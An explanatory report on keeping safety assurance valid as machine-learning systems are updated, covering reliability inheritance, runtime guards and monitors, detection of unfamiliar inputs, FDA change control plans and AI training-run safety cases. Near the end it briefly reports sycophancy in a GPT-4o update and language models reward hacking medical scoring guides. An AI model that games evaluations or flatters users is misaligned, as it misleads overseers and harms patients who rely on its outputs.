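In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor gives a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Few people could honestly supply that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor provides only the two statements, and the analysis uses the set of probabilities consistent with them that gives the worst result.

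Before any trial, the worst case is easy to calculate. The doubts of 1% and 10% may concern different situations, so they add up to 11%. In the other 89%, the new system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the doubtful 11%, the analysis assumes that it fails every time:

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

An expected failure rate of 11% is useless, but it falls quickly once the new system starts working:

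| Demands without a failure | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

A system that always fails would fail on the first demand, so a few successes rule out the worst possibilities. After 1,000 demands, which the warehouse fleet faces in a day, the assessor's confidence in the new version is nearly as high as it was in the old one.

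After that, the result stops improving, however long the new system runs. It never falls below 0.001 because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that, and the new one might be no better than the old. A bound from the new system's own record has no such lower limit. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the 3/n rule gives 0.0003. The two figures measure different things, but inheritance clearly helps most early in a release.

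An assessor can remove the floor by claiming that the old system may be perfect. If the assessor adds a 50% chance of perfection to the other beliefs, the worst case after 10,000 demands is 0.000037. This assumption might suit a small, formally verified brake controller, but it makes no sense for the camera model, which will sometimes miss a person.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a seemingly cautious shortcut. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start from the old system's probabilities and update them with the new system's successes. This is too optimistic because the updating gradually shifts probability towards very low failure rates, and "no worse" gives no reason to expect the new system to be much better. In one of their examples, the worst case after 100,000 demands without a failure is 2.6 failures per 100,000 demands, while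 the shortcut gives about 0.9.

The 90% is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and colleagues chose their figures for illustration and know of no case in which anyone has put a number on this belief. For the vehicle, engineers would have to get the number by comparing the two versions on the same pictures and checking what else had changed. A new warehouse layout would violate the assumption that the environment is the same, even if the model were identical. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed that conditions on the new rocket would be no more demanding for it.

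Frequent releases also erode the confidence inherited from earlier versions. If each weekly version is 90% likely to be no worse than the last, another 10% of doubt may accumulate every week. After nine updates, the developers could be sure of only a 9% chance that the original claim still held, and after ten that guaranteed chance would be zero. Each version therefore needs some failure-free operation of its own before the next one replaces it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the worst-case probability that software will get through a future period without failing, a measure that suits short-lived versions.

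### The fast path around the stages

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The update didn't change CrowdStrike's machine learning models, which ship with its main software, the sensor. The sensor did go through a staged release. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company's own staff used each new version first, followed by early adopters and then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

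The file that caused the crash contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sends out such rules separately so that it can react quickly to new attacks, and they did not go through the staged release. CrowdStrike released the file after an automatic validator had checked it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the format for these rules, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there. When the sensor tried to read the missing 21st value, Windows crashed. The validator had checked the rules as if all 21 values would be present.

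CrowdStrike released the file partly because four earlier sets of these rules had worked without trouble since March. But none of those sets had used the 21st field, so their record gave no evidence that rules using it would work.

A canary release to a few dozen machines would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that protected only machines that hadn't yet received it. The sensor starts while Windows is still loading, so a machine that already had the bad file could crash again before it downloaded a correction. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

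The company now sends new rules to a canary group first and then to successively larger groups, with time at each stage to collect data and roll back. It has also given customers more control over when and where they receive rules.

Staging delays customers' protection against new attacks, which is a reason to have a fast path for urgent updates. Cloudflare rebuilt its bot-detection file every five minutes for a similar reason. But the Netflix results suggest that a busy service can detect a drastic fault in a minute or two, so even an urgent update can usually spend ten minutes on 1% of machines.

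Teams often release changes to prompts, confidence thresholds and document collections through a fast path too, because engineers can make them without rebuilding the software. They tend to treat these changes as harmless adjustments to settings. It is better to base the number of stages on what a change could break. Lowering the vehicle's confidence threshold changes one number in a file, but it can affect braking as much as a new model would.

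## Monitors, guards and fallbacks in the running system

A new image model puts the warehouse vehicle's safety claim in doubt only because the claim depends on the model. Suppose the makers add a laser scanner at shin height, which measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and a short program that brakes when that distance gets too small. The scanner can't tell a worker from a pallet, but the program brakes for either. The claim that the vehicle stops before it hits anything in its path now depends on the scanner, the program and the brakes, and retraining the image model changes none of them.

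The scanner and its program form a guard, a separate check that can block or replace a learned component's output while the system runs. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) bases its approach to AI on guards. Engineers usually assure a critical part by understanding almost completely how it works, but nobody understands a neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore trust the network as little as they can and have simpler parts check its behaviour. They call this the dependability perspective, as opposed to the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to build confidence in the learned component itself. They accept that many real systems will need some of both.

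*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) criticizes AI safety frameworks for reducing risk mainly by adjusting the model, an approach it compares to a fox guarding a henhouse.

A guard could greatly reduce the work of re-assurance. Assessing the camera model took 30 days of the 90-day assessment described earlier. With the scanner in place, the makers would still test whether each new model does its job, but they would no longer have to wait for the result to support the collision claim.

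The claim still depends partly on the model, because the model's mistakes affect how often the guard has to act. If the guard fails once in 10,000 emergency stops and the model's mistakes lead to one stop a day, the guard will fail about once in 27 years. If an update raises that to ten stops a day, the guard will fail about once in 2.7 years. The safety case therefore needs a limit on how often the guard has to act, and these stops are easy to count.

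### How Simplex hands over control

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purposes were to test new controllers safely and to update control systems while they were running, so it has dealt with change from the start. In the warehouse it would work like this:

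1. The advanced function, which includes the image model, proposes a speed and direction.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle will be at the next check if it follows the proposal.
3. If the fallback could still stop the vehicle in time from there, the proposal goes ahead.
4. If not, a switch gives control to the fallback, a simple braking program that the makers have verified.

The monitor has to predict where the vehicle will be at the next check, because a vehicle that is already too close to an obstacle can't stop in time. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle moves at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. If a box is 2.3 metres away, the vehicle will be 2.1 metres from it at the next check, so it may continue. At 2.1 metres, continuing would leave only 1.9 metres by the next check, so the fallback brakes at once and the vehicle stops 10 centimetres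 from the box.

Zheng and colleagues point out that the fallback doesn't have to match the advanced function, so it can simply stop the machine even if it can't carry a pallet. For more complicated machines, they describe monitors that calculate all the states a system could reach in the next few moments, and this calculation also has to finish in time.

The prediction is accurate only if the model of the vehicle is accurate. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a nominal, or idealised, model. If the warehouse monitor assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, it still brakes only 2.1 metres from the box, and the vehicle hits the box at about 1.4 metres per second. If it always assumes a wet floor, it brakes at just over 4 metres, and most of those stops are unnecessary.

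The fallback's proven abilities therefore limit how freely the advanced function can act. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, loosen this limit by giving a mobile robot several fallback controllers and working out where each one is safe under current conditions while the robot runs. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

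In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested guards in a driving simulator. To simulate a learned driver failing to detect a parked obstacle, they replayed the commands it had given on an empty road. Without a guard, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With a laser-based guard, the car never hit the obstacle, but it also never finished the route, because each run ended when the car came to a full stop.

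Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, so the case for the guard rests mainly on a mathematical proof. The proof assumes that the sensors work, the car stays below a calculated speed and obstacles stand still, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

### When a guard is enough

The case for relying on a guard needs four conditions:

| Condition | How the scanner meets it | What would break it |
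|---|---|---|
| The guard can observe the hazard | It measures the distance to objects at shin height | A load that sticks out at head height |
| It acts in time | The brakes need 2 metres | A worker who steps out 1 metre ahead |
| It fails for different reasons from the component | It uses a laser and no training data | A speed sensor that both rely on |
| There is a safe state to move to | The vehicle can stand still | A stop that blocks a fire exit |

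A guard can sometimes observe a hazard without observing everything that causes it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of nuclear protection systems, which enforce limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature and don't need detailed measurements of the core. The same is true of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect that it is about to leave and turn it back, whatever the machine-learned pilot commands.

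Self-driving cars are much harder to guard, because a guard that checks the planned route needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding pedestrians usually takes a learned model. If the guard and the main system use the same description of the road and it omits a pedestrian, the guard will approve a route that hits that pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a car "unassuredly guarded", even if engineers have verified the guard's code.

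Conventional emergency braking avoids part of this problem but covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. Sudden braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback software has to keep it flying, and that software needs far more verification than a braking program.

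### Diversity and narrower conditions

One response is to build the guard's perception separately, with different training data or sensors, an approach called diversity. Multiplying the two failure rates still makes the pair look safer than it is, as with the vehicle's three consecutive pictures. Bloomfield and Rushby call that calculation naive because some scenes are hard for any system. They mention an accident in which another car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, and doubt that any training set included such a case. If each system fails once in 10,000 cases, and the guard also fails in a tenth of the cases where the main system does, both fail about once in 100,000 cases, rather than the once in 100 million that multiplying the rates gives.

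They see a better use of diversity in a nuclear plant's layers of protection. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects deviations, and a fully assured shutdown system acts if both fail. A car could similarly have a learned driver, a separate learned safety system and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the driver classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and is about to run over it. The safety system might change lanes before the emergency brake has to stop the car hard. The safety system needs only modest assurance because its purpose is to make hard stops rare.

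This division of work is sensible, but it still depends on the last layer. If no conventional guard can detect a car approaching from the side, the learned layers above have to prevent that collision, which brings back the original problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions it is meant for, into narrow sets of conditions they call micro-ODDs. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway might need cameras that look further ahead and a guard that reduces speed. Another assured component would have to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard. They think this component could be simple enough not to need AI, but this is a proposal without test results.

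It may be easier to change the job. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a driverless shuttle bus with its own track doesn't need sophisticated perception. The warehouse could likewise fence off the busiest aisles.

Bansal and colleagues let a guard use some learned outputs under strict rules. Their guard may use the car's lane detector because the lane and obstacle detectors don't use each other's output. It may not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, since one fault could then make both the guard and the detector fail. In a run with an obstacle in the next lane, the guard without lane data stopped the car, while the guard with lane data only reduced the throttle and let the car finish. The researchers concede that using learned outputs this way slightly reduces robustness. The lane and obstacle outputs also came from the same end-to-end model, so retraining it could change both.

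Systems built around a language model often have the same difficulty. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) expect that checking the output of these systems will usually take more AI, although conventional software can do it for some tasks. In the customer-service example, the server that rejects refunds above a fixed limit is a conventional guard.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

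Some guards examine the model's input instead of its output. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input, such as a picture, looks unlike the training data. If it does, the system ignores the model's answer or switches to a fallback.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives detailed measurements for one such detector. SMIRK is an experimental emergency-braking system for a simulated car on country roads. When its radar finds an object on a collision course, a camera model looks for a pedestrian. The detector then compresses the relevant part of the picture and rebuilds it. It learned to do this only on training pictures, so it makes larger errors on pictures unlike them. If the error is above a fixed threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake.

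Not braking is a reasonable response because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake if the system misses someone but can do nothing about a sudden stop for a traffic cone.

The team tried the detector on two sets of pictures with pedestrians or simple shapes such as cones and cubes. These are the results within 80 metres:

| Test set | False detections without the detector | With it | Missed pedestrians without the detector | With it |
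|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Independent verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

In the internal tests, the detector removed nearly all the false detections and added only 20 misses. In the verification, it added 2,762 misses, about 92% of them on pictures of a single figure, a male construction worker. None of the figures in either test set had appeared in training, but those in the internal tests wore casual or business clothes, as the training figures did.

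The camera model missed the construction worker in only 54 of 69,292 pictures, but the detector raised that to 2,600 by rejecting correct results. All the added misses in the verification were within 50 metres. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps ignoring it, so one wrong rejection could cancel the braking altogether.

SMIRK still met its requirements, missing 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres against a limit of 7%. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, it always began braking when it should have, but it hit two pedestrians who started very close. The team switched the detector off below 10 metres because it couldn't reliably distinguish people from cylinders at that range.

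Part of the difficulty of detecting unfamiliar inputs is fundamental. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors measure whether the model is unsure or its internal features look unusual, rather than whether the input differs from the training data. They trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common method rated a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, because the model had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats. Larger models and more data didn't solve the problem.

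Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* and found another weakness. Most methods did worse when the odd feature looked unlike the part of the picture that the model relies on. For a model that examines reddish skin lesions, one method detected red ink far better than black ink. Similarly, if a model is trained to look for orange safety jackets, a detector might miss a grey sheet hiding a worker more often than an orange sheet.

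Published rankings are a poor guide to choosing a detector. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the best method changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. Many detectors also use the model's internal features, so retraining the model changes the detector. For these detectors, the claim that the guard stays the same while the component changes does not hold.

### Harmful answers and blocked answers

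Wrongly rejecting a picture can lead to a death in SMIRK, but would just delay the warehouse vehicle if it were designed to stop for unfamiliar pictures. Any guard that sometimes blocks good results reduces availability somewhat to improve integrity.

Take a service that handles 1 million requests a day and produces 1,000 harmful errors. A guard catches 95% of the errors and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the good results:

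- harmful errors stopped: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- harmful errors missed: 1,000 − 950 = 50
- good results blocked: 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995

The guard wrongly blocks only one good result in 200, but good results are so much more common than bad ones that it blocks about five good results for every bad one. Users without a fallback lose about as many answers to these wrong blocks as they would to 44 hours of downtime a year.

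Suppose a stricter threshold catches 99% of the errors and wrongly blocks 3% of the good results. Each day it stops 40 more harmful errors and blocks 24,975 more good results, or about 624 for each extra error stopped. That would be far too many for film recommendations, but it might be reasonable for payments if the firm employs enough people to review about 31,000 blocked payments a day.

A fallback makes a strict threshold less disruptive because it can answer some of the blocked requests (an earlier section estimates how much downtime this can prevent). The makers also have to decide what the system does when the guard itself crashes. Letting everything through weakens integrity, and blocking everything stops the service.

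### A new model behind an old threshold

The 95% describes how well the guard catches one particular model's errors. Suppose an update halves the number of harmful errors, but the remaining ones are more fluent and score lower on the guard's scale. With the same threshold, the guard now catches only 60% of them:

| Per day | Old model | New model, same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors made | 1,000 | 500 |
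| Harmful errors stopped | 950 | 300 |
| Harmful errors that reach users | 50 | 200 |
| Good results blocked | 4,995 | 4,998 |
| All blocked results | 5,945 | 5,298 |

Four times as many harmful errors reach users, even though two figures appear to have improved: the model makes half as many errors, and the guard blocks 11% fewer results.

Spot checks would be slow to reveal this, because about one delivered result in 5,000 is now harmful and a team would have to check about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Testing the guard on the new model's errors before release is better. With 100 such errors, the difference between catching 95 and catching 60 would be obvious. The new model makes only one error in every 2,000 requests, so collecting them takes work, but testers can look for them with deliberately difficult requests.

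The scanner doesn't have this problem, because it measures the distance to a box the same way whichever model is driving. When the model changes, the evidence for a guard that enforces a physical limit or a maximum refund can stay valid. Evidence for a guard that recognises typical errors doesn't, so that guard's record should list the model version as a dependency.

Automatic monitoring can give some warning. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor on classifiers that screen for unsafe content. It correctly detected a change in the incoming text in 694 of 800 tests. In the others, the alarm went off before the change or on a comparison stream that hadn't changed. The tests changed only the inputs, so they don't show how well the monitor would handle a classifier update. A team also can't tell from this kind of alarm whether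 the guard has started to miss more errors.

### Measurements that reopen a claim

A safety performance indicator is a measurement from the running system that engineers link to a particular claim or assumption in the safety case and give a limit. If the measurement crosses the limit, that claim or assumption is in doubt until someone resolves the problem. An ordinary dashboard might show average braking performance, but without a limit set in advance for when the safety argument no longer holds.

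The warehouse vehicle could have these:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the vehicle by at least 1 metre per second every second | Deceleration in each full-braking stop | Any lower figure |
| The image model detects people at 5 metres or more | Pictures saved at each scanner stop | A clearly visible person whom the model hadn't reported |
| The guard rarely has to act | Scanner stops across the fleet | Nine or more in a day |

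The limit of nine assumes that stops happen independently and normally average two a day. Chance alone would then produce nine or more stops on about one day in 4,200, so a day like that soon after an update is worth investigating.

An assumption can be breached without an accident. Suppose a vehicle brakes in an empty aisle and slows by only 0.7 metres per second every second. Nobody was in danger, but the assumption about the brakes is false, and the vehicle may next have to stop for a person. The makers can limit its speed to 1.4 metres per second while they trace the affected evidence, as they would after any other change. At that speed, the vehicle needs only 1.4 metres to brake, even on that floor.

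Teams can also use indicators to check whether a system has left the conditions its safety case covers. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, illustrate a process for keeping safety arguments up to date with the example of an automated vehicle's response to leaving its operating domain. They want teams to start the argument during the earliest design work, and to monitor and update it after release. The example is not a fleet trial.

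Companies already collect plenty of measurements but seldom connect them to the assurance argument. Nirujan and colleagues found that the mechanisms in their 44 studies rarely linked signals from a running system to both the evidence and the people responsible for it. In the warehouse, the maintenance team could have a month of data showing weak braking while the safety case was still based on a dry floor.

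## Approving future changes in advance

A safety performance indicator sets in advance what would reopen a claim. A regulator can also set in advance what a new version has to achieve before it enters service, so that nobody has to repeat the full review for every update. This usually works as follows:

1. The maker describes a class of future changes, such as retraining the image model on new pictures from the same camera.
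2. The maker writes down how it will test each change and what counts as a pass.
3. A regulator or another authorizing official reviews this plan along with the product and approves both.
4. When the maker later makes a change of that kind, it runs the agreed tests, keeps the records, and releases the new version if it passes.

Approving changes in advance moves the slow human judgement to the start. Suppose assessors spend 90 days on the warehouse vehicle and another 20 on a plan for retraining its image model. If the agreed tests take three days, the makers can release a new model every week. But the assessors never see those later models. They have approved only the tests, so a harmful change that the tests can't detect will go into service with official permission.

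### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. Under a law of December 2022, a maker can skip that submission if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the agency has already authorized. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in a plan for a device that uses AI, and the FDA's 2025 edition of this guidance keeps the same three parts. The warehouse vehicle isn't a medical device, but a plan for it could use the same format:

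| Part | What it covers | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether people or software will install them | Retrain the image model on new warehouse pictures, at most once a week |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with the pass marks | The new model must detect people at 5 metres or more, within the half second allowed |
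| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Training on night-shift pictures may weaken detection by day |

The FDA wants a plan to contain only a few specific changes, each linked to the tests that will check it. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and accepting images from another make of scanner, but not giving the software a new medical purpose.

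One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows the limits of such a plan. An intensive-care monitor uses an AI model to raise an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, but the maker needs a new submission to claim this ability because the plan contained no tests for it.

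The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original guards against the slow drift described earlier. If the original monitor detects 94% of unstable patients and the margin is 2 percentage points, no later version may fall below 92%.

If a new version misses a pass mark, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Repeating the test is reasonable when a data file was corrupt, but a maker under pressure might be too quick to find such a cause.

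Departing from an authorized plan can break the law, even though the guidance itself is not legally binding. The FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded" and could seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

The agency will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, or in which devices adapt differently at each hospital. It regards automatic changes as more complex and suggests limiting how far they can go. Local adaptation makes evidence harder to gather, because a device in 50 hospitals could exist in 50 versions, each with a fiftieth of the operating record.

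### How makers have used the plans

The FDA authorized 168 AI devices in 2024, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The final guidance on these plans came out only in December of that year, so the share may have grown since. The plans give makers permission to update their devices, but the figure doesn't measure how many updates they released.

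Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to the device that followed a plan the FDA had authorized along with the original version. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The protocol also required a comparison with the previous version to confirm that the new one was not meaningfully worse for any subgroup tested.

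Supporters of these plans argue that repeated reviews also do harm. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* adds that traditional approval assumes a product will stay as it was on the day of approval, so it is poorly suited to models that makers keep retraining. This case would be much stronger with a count of the updates released under plans, the weeks saved and the faults found afterwards.

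### A pass mark for sensitivity

A pass mark has to allow for chance, because a model can do well on a small test by luck. Suppose a plan requires an updated model to show a sensitivity above 0.90 at the lower end of a 95% interval, which is the range of true values reasonably consistent with the test result. The usual approximation is:

lower end = score − 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of positive cases)

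The positive cases are the test patients who have the disease. The updated model detects 93% of them:

| Positive cases | Detected | Lower end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 372 | 0.93 − 0.025 = 0.905 | Pass |
| 200 | 186 | 0.93 − 0.035 = 0.895 | Fail |

Two hundred cases are too few to rule out a sensitivity below 0.90, so the failure doesn't show that the model is bad. A model that scores 0.93 needs about 280 positive cases to pass. If one patient in 20 has the disease, the maker has to test about 5,600 people to find that many, which could easily take longer than the retraining.

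The plan should also name the formula, because a maker who could choose one after seeing the result could sometimes decide whether the model passes. For example, if the model detects 371 of the 400, the approximation above gives a lower end of 0.902, which passes, but Wilson's formula, another standard method, gives 0.898, which fails.

### Testing on the same patients again

The calculation is valid for a model whose developers know nothing about the test cases. Collecting cases from 400 new patients for every update is slow and expensive, so makers will want to reuse the old ones.

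Every extra test is another chance for a lucky result, as it is when engineers check a canary release too often. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.90 should pass about 2.5% of the time, but if a developer tested 20 such models, each on new patients, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Testing them all on the same 400 patients would lower this figure, because similar models would tend to pass or fail together. But reusing the patients creates a worse problem, because developers can adapt their models to them.

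Suppose a model detects 360 of the 400 cases. The developers study the 40 it missed and adjust it until it detects 12 of them. It now scores 372 out of 400 and passes, although it may still detect only 90% of cases in new patients. This can happen even if the developers never see the scans, because they can learn from each score which adjustments suit these particular patients.

The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this, but doesn't prescribe a method. A maker could give the test set to a separate team that reports only "pass" or "fail", and limit the number of attempts. To allow ten attempts at one update, it could divide the 2.5% by ten, which changes the 1.96 in the formula to about 2.81. A score of 0.93 on 400 patients would then have a lower end of 0.894 and fail. To pass with the same score, the maker would need about 570 positive cases.

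That correction holds as long as the developers learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Testing the next update on data from new patients is still better, partly because an old test set may no longer represent the scanners and patients in today's hospitals.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory for a related problem, in which an AI system judges one study after another while its decision procedure keeps changing. For example, the system might decide whether a test product is equivalent to a reference product. The theory is meant to control how often the system accepts a false claim, and it allows the system to refer a study to a human expert. A change control plan likewise needs an allowance for false passes that lasts as long as the maker keeps releasing updates.

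### Continuous authorization for defence software

The US defence department also approves changes in advance, through what it calls continuous authorization to operate. Its February 2022 memorandum sets three main conditions: continuous monitoring of security controls, the ability to respond to attacks as they happen, and an approved process for building and releasing software. An official who is satisfied that a team meets all three can let it release new versions without authorizing each one. This approval covers the team's process and monitoring, whereas the FDA approves a list of changes.

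The Software Engineering Institute objected in a 2023 briefing to the Army that continuous authorization covers cybersecurity but leaves out other mission-critical properties. For the warehouse vehicle, it might confirm that a new image model came from the right build system, carried a valid signature and used no software with known security holes. The model could meet all these conditions and still not detect people until they are 2.8 metres away, when the vehicle needs 3 metres to stop.

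The institute adds that assurance arguments can't keep up with frequent releases as automated tests can, because no tool can evaluate the arguments automatically. It proposes using the analysis contracts described earlier to solve this. It was working with the Army's System Readiness Directorate to express an airworthiness qualification plan in this form, so that engineers could see which check had failed, on what data and why.

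Approving safety changes step by step, or incremental certification, is still mostly a goal in defence. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) note that forces buy hardware over decades but need to update its software and AI models within days or hours. They recommend that Europe demonstrate incremental certification between 2027 and 2029.

### Substantial modification and vehicle updates

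The EU's AI Act achieves something similar through its definition of a "substantial modification". A high-risk AI system needs a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and another after any substantial modification. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with those requirements and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. When a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

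According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the United States leaves such decisions to sector agencies such as the FDA, while the EU addresses continual learning in the AI Act. They also differ in who approves the plan. Under the AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for many high-risk uses, so no outsider has to agree that the planned changes are safe or that the tests are good enough.

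These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Under UN Regulation 156, on software updates for road vehicles, an approval authority inspects the manufacturer's system for managing updates and certifies it for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything in the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that model. If it doesn't, the manufacturer records the finding and releases the update. Otherwise, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an over-the-air installation fails.

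Under Regulation 156, manufacturers therefore don't need a review for updates that don't affect the approval, but the regulation provides no faster process for changing approved braking software. It also relies heavily on the manufacturer's change-impact analysis. If a team wrongly concludes that a new camera driver doesn't affect braking, the authority may never learn of the change.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

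On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar discipline for models still in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward, so the model's behaviour changes throughout the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

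*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. OpenAI wants the argument much earlier, while the model is still changing. That argument, like a change control plan, would have to cover versions that don't exist yet, but a frontier model may acquire abilities that nobody listed in advance.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report by 卜 (Bu), describes the procedure in more detail. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

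OpenAI had begun to use safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

All of this is company policy, and the September statement creates no legal duty for anyone. OpenAI writes the rules, its own executives decide whether the evidence is good enough, and it can change the rules when it likes. A device maker that departs from an authorized plan can have its product seized, but the statement provides no outside penalty if OpenAI breaks its own policy by continuing a run without a safety case.

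### Harmful changes that pass every test

The main objection to advance approval is that a harmful change can meet every pass mark in the plan. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o looked good in most of the company's evaluations because none measured sycophancy. A regulator that had approved those evaluations in advance would have allowed the update.

Averages can hide the harm too. Suppose 20 of the 400 patients in the earlier example have a rare form of the disease:

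| | Old version detects | New version detects |
|---|---|---|
| Common form | 354 of 380 | 364 of 380 |
| Rare form | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| All patients | 372 of 400 (93%) | 374 of 400 (93.5%) |

The new version passes the test by a wider margin than the old one, but it misses half the patients with the rare form. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers which high-risk subgroups and difficult cases they will test, and whether a gain in one measure could hide an unacceptable loss in another. Answering these questions would reveal the fault if someone had listed the rare form and collected data from enough patients who have it.

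Training a model to do well on a measure makes that measure less trustworthy. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses updates that developers select because a language model has judged them better. It cites evidence that models trained on medical scoring guides learn to earn points without doing the job better (reward hacking), and that judges from different model families make the same mistakes. The paper acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from preprints that have not yet been peer reviewed.

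As a safeguard, it proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way, which the maker would document under the plan's modification protocol. The FDA's guidance requires separate test data and a justified standard for correct answers, but it sets no thresholds for validating a language model as a judge. The proposal is untested. Clinical evaluation is also slow, so makers would lose some of the speed the plan was meant to provide.

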